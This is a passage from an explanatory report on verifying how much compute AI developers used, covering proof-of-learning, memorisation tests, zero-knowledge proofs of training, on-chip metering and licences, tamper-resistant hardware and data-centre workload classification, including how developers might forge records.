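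## Proving how a model was trained

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would check a weight snapshot from a chip against the owner's training transcript. This check works only if the transcript is genuine, and an owner that has broken a rule has a strong incentive to supply a false one. Researchers had already studied a milder version of this problem to settle disputes over who owns a model.

### Re-running parts of the training

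*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a way for a developer to show that it trained a model and did not steal it. During training, the developer saves the model's weights every $k$ steps, along with the settings and a list of the data used in each step. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent a training history that ends in them. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards to such a history takes at least as much computation as training.

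The Verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, because a thief could otherwise train a stolen model slightly further and claim that its stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. In one experiment with a small image classifier, the test detected non-random weights after an average of seven training steps, when the model was 10.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

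Next, the Verifier finds the largest jumps between successive checkpoints and re-runs those segments. Starting from checkpoint $W_t$, it repeats the $k$ steps on the same data, gets its own result $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Honest training usually moves in small steps, while an invented history tends to have a gap somewhere, so the largest jumps are the best place to look. If the developer saves ten checkpoints in each pass through the data and the Verifier re-runs one segment per pass, checking costs a tenth as much as training.

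The tolerance has to be larger than the difference between two honest repetitions and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues repeated a training run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Repeating a single step gave weights that differed by 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models. After 200 passes through the data, the difference was 96% of that distance. A Verifier therefore can't repeat a whole run and compare the final weights, but it can check short segments. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass, which many developers do anyway, kept the difference well below the distance between unrelated models.

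Because of the tolerance, re-running a segment shows only that a checkpoint is plausible. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many sets of weights can lie within $\delta$ of the right answer. Later researchers showed that forged records could pass the original checks, partly by exploiting this tolerance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed scaling the method and making it withstand attackers as unsolved problems.

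### A cheat who knows the real run

Shavit called the version that regulators need a "proof of training transcript". The Verifier must accept a genuine transcript with high probability. It must also reject any transcript with substantially different data or settings, unless the forger uses more than $F$ computing time. Checking must take at most $J$, which is much smaller than $F$.

Checking whether a developer broke a training rule is harder than settling an ownership dispute over a model. A thief has to invent a training history, but the developer did the real training and can edit a genuine record. Jia and colleagues only had to make forgery take as much compute as training, since a thief with that much compute could train its own model. A developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use that much compute again to forge the record.

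A developer that lies about its training compute would usually understate it to stay under a threshold, whereas a model thief claims computation it never did. A test that catches skipped training is therefore little help in detecting hidden extra training.

Shavit suggested several defences without claiming that together they make a secure protocol. The Prover would have to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, so that it couldn't report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. The chip's firmware would log a hash of the settings and data before training, when nobody yet knows which weights a snapshot will capture. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheating Prover would have to commit to a transcript without knowing how inspectors would examine it.

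### Testing what a model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, from Toronto and Harvard, found a cheaper test than re-running. A language model remembers a passage best just after training on it, and then gradually forgets. They measured this for a passage $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

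A passage's score is how much lower the model's loss is on that passage than its average loss on text it has never seen. If those losses are 2.8 and 3.0, the score is 0.2. When a transcript lists a passage in the seventh segment, its score should jump at the seventh checkpoint and then fade. The Verifier can test this on 1% of the data without doing any training.

They also made the training data determine the random seed:

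$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ joins strings, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number the Prover picks. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If the Prover later changes even one character of the declared data, the seed changes, and the saved checkpoints no longer match the data order the new seed produces.

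Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They then tried out several ways of cheating:

- **Splicing two runs together.** The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the data from before it.
- **Averaging two checkpoints to invent the ones between.** The invented checkpoints don't remember the data they supposedly trained on.
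- **Claiming data that the model never saw.** The test picked up even small omissions, and the Verifier can confirm them by re-running the segment.
- **Training on extra data in secret.** The memory test fails, because the Verifier doesn't know which text to try. Re-running the segment did reveal the extra data, even when it was only 5% of one segment.

Training on secret extra data is the violation that matters most for a compute threshold. Re-running every segment would take too much compute, and Choi and colleagues concede that a Verifier could miss a modest addition to a few segments. But each segment is an eighteenth of the run, so 5% more data in one segment adds only about 0.3% to the training compute, which would rarely take a model across a threshold. That much data might still be enough to plant a backdoor, so the method gives much weaker support to rules about what a model may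 learn.

The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, and re-running one of the 18 segments would add about 5.6%. Shavit had argued that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, though, 1.3% is about four times the compute used to train GPT-3.

The memory effect became clearer as models grew from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models, but it seemed weaker near the end of training. The approach also needs a Verifier whom the Prover trusts with its weights, data and code, or a neutral cluster like the one Shavit proposed. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its training data during training and the data can't be hashed in advance.

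### Making two runs match exactly

Even without cheating, two runs of the same training produce different weights because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a calculator that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. An AI chip splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. The order of addition depends on how the chip divides the work and which thread finishes first, and these vary with the number of processing units, the size of the chip's fast memory and small delays in fetching data. Different kinds of chip therefore add the same numbers in different orders. Each training step starts from the slightly different weights left by the last step, so the differences grow.

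Srivastava, Arora and Boneh at Stanford removed this drift between chips in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits, which usually erases the differences because they are in the last digits. Rounding fails when a value is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. So the trainer also logs which way it rounded, and an auditor with a different chip copies the trainer's choice in the close cases.

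Since the weights now match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes, which leaves no error tolerance for a forger to exploit. Each side arranges its checkpoint hashes in a tree, where each higher hash is computed from the two below it, so the top hash depends on every checkpoint. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

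Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip when training a 23-million-parameter image model and fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor repeats the entire run and sees all of it, so the method suits a customer who suspects a training service of cheating better than it suits routine government checks. It is secure only if at least one auditor is honest.

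The rounding logs are the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. For GPT-2, they took up about 20 megabytes per training step of 512 tokens, or about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, logging the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take about 600 petabytes, even if the model were as small as GPT-2. The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the logged values, so the logs could be much smaller, but nobody yet knows how to predict which values the auditor will need. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many chips to later work.

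Liu and Sharma (2026), from Stanford and New York University, have since tested a method of verifying training on several chips at once in *Training Witnesses*. They combine quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour with occasional challenges to replay part of the training, and a Verifier that wants more certainty can issue more challenges. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, both with a full copy of the model on each chip and with the model split across chips, the two common ways to spread out training. They report minimal overhead for the trainer. A Verifier can also check whether a particular piece of data was in the training set. To make published research trustworthy, they have set up a leaderboard of certified runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the same month, presents a fully auditable training run. These results are only limited evidence that such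 methods would withstand a company or state hiding a forbidden model, which would have much more to gain from cheating than academics do.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, someone has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. Someone who can see the colours is always right, while someone guessing has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After enough correct answers, the friend is sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

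To prove a computation in this way, software rewrites it as a huge set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The Prover then generates a short file showing that it has numbers that satisfy the equations. Anyone can check the file later without contacting the Prover. In principle, this lets regulators verify that a particular dataset produced a particular model without seeing either.

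*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago and the University of Illinois, presents a system for proving how small image classifiers and recommender systems were trained. The developer publishes hashes that commit it to the data and the weights without revealing them. It takes the order of the data from a public source of randomness and proves that each training step was done correctly. An outsider can then ask a question about the hidden data, such as whether any training image resembles a copyrighted one, and get an answer with a proof. That audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs.

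For an image model with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. The trained models' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of normally trained ones. The system reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect data tampering that happened before the developer committed to the data.

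A long training run would need many such proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Maryland and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, solves this by making each new proof cover all the earlier ones. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the training was. But each step still needs its own proof, which took 22 minutes to produce for an image model with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 images per step. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited a comparable step in six seconds, about 220 times faster.

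The system is far too slow to prove the training of a frontier model. Such a network takes roughly 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP per step on 16 small images, so the system proved about 11 million FLOP a second. An H100 at 35% utilisation trains about 30 million times as fast. At the proof system's speed, proving a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 28 billion years on one machine and 28,000 years on a million of them. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes proofs that a developer can produce out of training order, which helps to spread the work over many machines but doesn't remove it.

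Research on proofs of training has advanced quickly. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early papers dealt with simple models such as logistic regression, and until very recently researchers considered proofs for large neural networks impractical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies these proofs to fine-tuning, a smaller and therefore more realistic target than full training.

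*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), from Northwestern, Google, University College London and the University of Illinois, raises a different objection. A developer can run the training correctly and still bias the model by choosing a convenient random seed, and a proof of each step would not reveal that. Their method instead proves that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one. It also takes less computation, because the size of the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But it works only for convex problems, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Training a large neural network isn't a convex problem, so the remedy there is to restrict the choice of seed, as Choi and colleagues did, or to use public randomness.

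### Auditing the finished model

A regulator that cares about a model's abilities may not need its full training history. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) shows how an auditor could test a model without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing the test questions. Both sides send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor. The environment runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A customer who later uses the model in such an environment can check that it is the one the auditor tested.

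They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's cloud, running the sealed environment on an ordinary processor. They put the cost at 2.2 times that of the same processor without the protection and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure seems to compare the unprotected processor with a GPU, because their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the sealed environment, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost about five times as much as normal use.

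Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits each, so that it would fit into memory, lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. An auditor who tests the compressed model for dangerous abilities could therefore underestimate the full model. Everyone must also trust the company that makes the hardware. Running the audit on several companies' hardware reduces the risk of a false result but raises the risk of a leak, since a breach of any one company's hardware would expose the weights.

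The audit does not measure how much compute went into the model, but it would complement a transcript check well. If the hash in the audit's signed statement matched that of the transcript's last checkpoint, a regulator would know that both results apply to the same model.

### Cost, secrecy and scale

| Method | Largest model shown | Cost | What the Verifier learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | 23 million parameters | Storing checkpoints, re-running chosen segments | The saved weights, and the data for those segments |
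| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus any re-run segments | Everything |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus a full repeat by the auditor | Everything |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Minimal for the trainer | Fingerprints, and whatever a replay needs |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | 22 minutes per step of 16 images | That the training was correct |
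| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | About 3.5 million | 48–328 seconds per image | The architecture and the answer to each question |
| Schnabl and colleagues (finished models only) | 8 billion | 48 times the price of a GPU | The test score |

Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table whose training anyone checked. Its training also used almost six million times as much compute as the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, which used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

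The methods that need little compute reveal everything to the Verifier, and those that preserve secrecy are far too slow for large models. For now, the practical compromise is to run the low-compute tests inside a neutral cluster, where secrecy depends on isolating the cluster rather than on cryptography. The compute needed is manageable, since 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation could do 1.3% of a 10^25 FLOP run in a little over four days. The harder requirement is for the cluster's chips to reproduce the Prover's training closely enough, which could be difficult if the Prover uses chips of its own design.

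Even a perfect check of one transcript would miss some of the compute that a legal threshold may count, such as the compute used to generate synthetic training text. It would also miss some of the compute used in reinforcement learning. A Verifier can replay the weight updates if the Prover saved the model's attempts at each task, but can't tell from them how many other attempts the model generated and the Prover discarded, because discarded attempts don't affect the weights.

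## Metering and reporting built into the chip

Discarded reinforcement-learning attempts leave no trace in a model's weights, but a meter built into the chip would include them in its total because it counts arithmetic whether or not the developer keeps the result. The meter could report that total without revealing the model. Zero-knowledge proofs could also keep the model secret, but *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, calls purely cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and favors hardware-based verification instead.

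### From the meter to the Verifier

O'Gara and colleagues call the basic procedure compute accounting. It has five steps:

1. The chip generates a private key and a matching public key, ideally in a separate security module. The private key never leaves the module. The Verifier keeps the public key in a registry, next to the name of the chip's owner.
2. While the chip trains a model, a meter counts its activity.
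3. Software in a trusted execution environment reads the meter.
4. The security module uses the private key to compute a signature for that reading.
5. The chip sends the reading and the signature to the Verifier, who checks them with the public key.

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the private key can produce one. If the owner changes a single digit of the reading, the signature no longer matches. The chip should make its own keys, because a factory that made them might keep a copy. The Verifier would also put a new random number in each request, and the chip would sign it along with the reading, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.

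The signature proves which chip sent the number but doesn't prove that the number is right, so the meter needs as much protection as the key. AI chips already have performance counters for arithmetic, memory traffic and data sent to other chips. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow, and the user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues want meters that the user can't reset and that keep their value when the chip is switched off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. They therefore propose saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough energy for one last save if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could hide most of the chip's work by cutting the power just before each save.

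Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, are the simplest thing to count and relatively hard to falsify, but they give only an upper bound on the compute used. If the chips ran at 35% utilisation, a regulator who converted cycles to FLOP at peak speed would record a run of 10^25 FLOP as almost 3 × 10^25. Developers near a threshold would presumably ask for a more precise measure. Counting several things at once would also make cheating harder, because the false counts would have to be consistent with each other.

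### Joining the counts of many chips

A signed count doesn't show which model the work went into. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that says it uses 80% of its data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, but uses all of it for one training run. A developer could also present a long run as several short, unrelated ones.

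Their solution is to count every operation that could have influenced a given output. This requires a component, which they call an interlock, that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. The interlock keeps a log of the chips that have contributed so far, with a separate count for each:

1. At the start, the operator switches the chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new ID and sets its count to zero.
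2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own log. If a chip is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

Each chip's count has to stay separate because chips send results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which adds up to the correct 3,000.

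The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the ID and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, while the chips typically exchange gigabytes of data. A full record of every operation would be far harder to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips.

A developer could evade the log by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary training data, which would reset the compute count to zero. One remedy is for an auditor to inspect outside data and sign its hash. The other is for the system to accept outside data only if its hash was recorded months earlier. If the system halted every run at 10^26 FLOP and the required wait were three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs and nine waits, or more than two years. A delay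 of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from secretly splitting one run into several parallel runs, because chips in the same run exchange data so often.

Counting by influence gives a much broader total than any current law. For the invented model used earlier to compare counting rules, the log would include the training of the larger model that wrote some of its training text, bringing the total to about 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 1.12 × 10^25 under the EU's rule. A regulator with a narrower rule would have to subtract some entries. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log can also undercount, because it can miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a reasoning task. The chip's own meter includes that work, so a regulator would want both figures.

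### Limits on connections, and licences that expire

A developer could also report honestly on some of its chips and leave out the rest. A Verifier therefore needs to know which chips worked together. The hardware that shows this could also limit which chips can work together, and O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for doing so in cases where the risk justifies it.

Chips in a fixed set can exchange data at full speed with one another but only very slowly with anything outside. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment from BIS, would limit outside traffic to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 between H100s. Another design uses an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and blocks connections above a maximum number that a regulator can change. Chips could enforce a limit by encrypting everything they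 send and sharing the decryption key only with authorised partners.

Fixed sets are awkward to run because chips in large clusters regularly fail and need replacing. A more serious problem for both designs is that developers are learning to train models on separate clusters that seldom exchange data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, so a cap would still hinder a frontier developer today, but it is becoming less useful.

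Licences limit the work itself. A licence is a signed file that lets one chip do a fixed amount of computation, and when the meter reaches that amount the chip stops or slows down. In a design from the research organisation RAND, it drops to 1% of its normal performance. The chip makes three checks before it accepts a licence:

- The signature must match the issuer's public key, which the chip holds in memory that nobody can alter. This rules out forgeries.
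- The licence number must be higher than the last one, so the owner can't use a licence twice.
- The device ID must be the chip's own, so one licence can't unlock a thousand chips.

A secure clock would let licences expire, which would prevent owners from stockpiling them and using them all at once. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, so the idea already works commercially. Licences don't need an internet connection, since an operator can carry them in by hand. But whoever issues them can shut down other people's chips, which critics call a "kill switch".

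### An extra processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious design puts metering, signing and licensing into a separate computer next to the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. David Dalrymple, one of the report's four authors, had the original idea. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described an early version in which instructions had to pass through a "compliance processor" before the AI chip could load them.

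In the 2025 version, a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor". The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can read the data and instructions going in and out and encrypt whatever leaves. It runs the checks locally and sends out only a signed conclusion, for example that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without the exact figure. The plan is to publish the processor's full design, which would let rival states inspect it.

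The guarantee processor can check what the AI chip computed by repeating a random sample of the operations and comparing the results. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 processing blocks, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's computing power could keep up with one of them.

Owners could use the system only to prove things about their own work, or governments could use it to enforce rules. For enforcement, the processor might block the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. It would accept an update only if enough governments on a list had signed it, so no government could impose a rule alone.

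A chip can show what computation took place, but even better engineering won't let it show what people do with the result. Petrie and colleagues point out that searching a computer system for security holes looks the same on the chip whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

### How close the designs are to working

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each on a four-point scale. Seven were for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement.

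| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, attestation with commercial trusted execution environments |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | On-chip FLOP metering, proof of training, flexHEG claims, off-switches |
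| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval, on-chip networking limits |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, are the least mature. A national regulator can manage with billing records and cloud providers' customer checks, but rival states can't rely on each other's companies for this information.

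The mismatch is only partial, because Ansari also rates physical inspection and chip registries as well suited to a treaty, and both are available now or soon. An inspectorate could therefore start by counting chips and visiting buildings, but it would have little means of checking what the chips had done. As Ansari acknowledges, the ratings are one person's reading of published work, with no panel of experts involved.

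In *How to Catch a GPU*, from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are less worried by the delay. Four of the eight treaty proposals they compared include on-chip verification, always alongside other checks such as inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If these leave doubt, inspectors can cut the power to the building. They see the chip mechanisms mainly as a way to avoid a shutdown by letting permitted work continue. They also expect governments to lose track of small hidden clusters before losing control of the chips they already monitor. Their approach works only for states that have already made the largest concession, which is accepting inspectors in their data centres.

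### Physical tampering

Security engineers designed trusted execution environments mainly for cloud computing, where a customer wants protection from other customers and from the cloud company's software. In AI verification, the verifier must guard against the machine's owner, who has physical access to it and as much time as an attack takes. Researchers at several universities have broken commercial trusted execution environments when they had physical access to the hardware, and Ansari lists a series of flaws in Intel's. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version for AI chips could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, gave $45,500 to David Oswald and Qifan Wang at Durham University to study how information leaks from protected AI chips that serve language models.

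The usual defense against physical tampering is a more secure case. A fine conducting mesh in its walls can detect a drill, and the chip can then erase its keys or permanently disable itself by blowing internal fuses. Companies already sell small security processors protected this way. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest US government rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But an AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the case. The sensors also have to be extremely reliable. If each chip gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 27 a day, and each alarm might destroy an expensive processor.

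For checking past work, it is enough that tampering leaves visible damage, as in Shavit's inspections. A licence needs a chip that destroys itself, because it has to restrain an owner who no longer cares about being caught. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion by considering who might attack the chip. Ordinary companies will look for flaws in software, which existing techniques can mostly fix. A state could open up a chip in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Ansari worries more about a back door added during design or manufacture, since it would spread to every chip in a production run.

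The argument about expense holds for simple meters. To hide a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation, an owner would have to falsify the readings of about 11,000 H100s. The argument is weaker for designs in which chips certify one another. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. Similarly, one compromised interlock could pass on other chips' results with most of the log missing. The Verifier might notice that the chips' own meters recorded far more compute than the log, but the developer could say that the rest went into failed experiments.

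### Privacy, speed and lead times

Developers fear that a reporting channel will leak their secrets. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a back door so that government agencies could listen to calls. Public opposition and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues propose monitoring only large clusters of the most powerful chips, publishing the mechanism's design, and having chips disclose information only with the owner's knowledge. A chip can also enforce a rule itself without reporting anything. That protects secrets better but gives whoever writes the rules more power over the owner, so easing one of the two main fears about these mechanisms tends to worsen the other.

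The cost in performance depends mostly on how much data the chip has to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate for an H100:

| Traffic to encrypt | Share of the chip's computing power |
| --- | --- |
| Links to the rest of the server | 0.5% |
| Fast links to other chips | 3% |
| All traffic to the chip's own memory | 11% |

Ansari says that published work has not addressed the overhead of routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Initial estimates leave out delays, which matter when thousands of chips wait for one another. Dedicated encryption circuits would reduce the overhead. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an overhead of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the system.

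Time may be the hardest constraint. A new on-chip circuit takes roughly two to four years to reach production, and then the new chips have to replace those already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the two stages together take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Ansari's sources imply 5.5 to 8 years, so a project that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such designs until some point between 2032 and 2036.

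Other changes are quicker. Engineers can add a small processor to the circuit board in months and write new firmware in weeks. Firmware can also reach chips already in use, though normally only the manufacturer can sign it. But an owner can remove an added part more easily than a circuit inside the chip, and firmware is only as secure as the hardware it runs on. As a middle course, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card that connects chips to the rest of the data centre. Data already flows through this card, and Amazon already makes its own. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project with $10 million to $100 million could have a version ready in two to four years if the card fits easily into existing servers.

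Unmetered chips will also remain usable after the replacement period. Petrie and Aarne count a chip as replaced once it is no longer useful for frontier training, but 11,000 old H100s will still be enough to cross a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

### What engineers have built

According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured the guarantee processor or the off-switch design, or tested either against physical attack. Existing hardware provides some of the parts. An H100 has counters for FLOP and data traffic, a secret key installed by Nvidia at the factory, and a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing software that uses such keys to sign a record of the code and data behind a model. In April 2025, Nvidia's protected mode still worked only within a single server, so it couldn't cover a frontier training run. Ansari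 considers repurposed counters the cheapest way to regulate cooperative domestic companies, but the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them.

Most of the money aimed at closing the gap has come from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round intended to show that flexHEGs are feasible, backed by Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* (2025), Longview Philanthropy invited prototypes, enclosures that could fit around existing chips, and attempts to break them.

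Companies and armed forces may pay for similar hardware to protect their own secrets. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect a model while someone is attacking the hardware. *Factsheet GUARD 2026* (2026), from the US microelectronics consortium MMEC, describes a project to develop a secure graphics processor for military and commercial use. Petrie and colleagues count on this kind of demand, along with export controls, to pay for most of the components. It would not pay for the part that matters most to a Verifier, which is protecting the meter from the chip's owner, because a company guarding its own chips against thieves does not need that protection.

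One flexHEG prototype exists, and it sits outside the chip. It measures the chip's power use in fine detail, and an owner can't falsify those measurements without physical changes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) tests how much such measurements can reveal about a chip's computation. The researchers ran matrix multiplications of known size for about 1.5 seconds at a time and divided the energy used by the number of operations. In one experiment, they added undeclared computation to a declared burst to imitate a cheating owner. They couldn't fix the chip's clock speed on their platform, and it drifted between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz, so they had to sort their measurements by speed.

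## Identifying training across a whole data centre

Measuring a chip's power from outside has a large advantage over building a meter into it, because nobody has to redesign the chip. An overseer could start with existing data centres, either by asking the operator for power data or by attaching its own instruments to the cables. The aim is to work out whether a group of chips is training a model, running one for customers ("inference") or doing something else, which researchers call workload classification. Neither approach gives an exact FLOP count.

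### What a cloud provider already knows

Many AI developers rent their chips from companies that have to know how many they supplied and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that these compute providers should have legal duties to help regulators. Its eight authors came from Oxford, GovAI, the Harvard Kennedy School and two Washington think tanks. Under the proposal, providers would protect customers' models from theft, keep records of large users, verify who those users are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Governments already rely on other industries in a similar way, requiring airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to keep records that help stop money laundering.

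At a minimum, providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its compute without reading the customer's code or data. The main signals suggest different things:

| Signal | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | An upper limit on the customer's FLOP | What the chips did |
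| Number of chips with fast links between them | Thousands linked for weeks suggest a large training run | Large companies also serve customers from thousands of chips |
| Network traffic | Heavy traffic between chips suggests training, and small flows of text to and from users suggest inference | Training on several sites may need little traffic between them |
| Power | High draw with a regular dip suggests training, and irregular draw suggests inference | Other repetitive jobs can have a similar rhythm |

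Chip-hours are the hardest of these to dispute. Even at peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2.8 million H100-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A provider can rule out any customer who rented fewer hours than that, presumably nearly all of them, without examining any workloads.

Billing and hardware data won't show what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test. A more serious problem is that the largest developers own their data centres or work very closely with a provider, as OpenAI has with Microsoft. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips, but the company would then be reporting on itself. They also warn that customers could move to countries with looser rules. In a 2023 order, since revoked, President Biden told US providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report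 when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover domestic customers too.

### How workload classification works

Classification depends on physical differences between training and inference. In training, chips compute for a moment, exchange results, and start again together, so their power use rises and falls in step, about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the problems these swings cause for power companies, describes facilities whose load drops from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and recovers just as fast. Power use during inference is more irregular because users send requests at random times.

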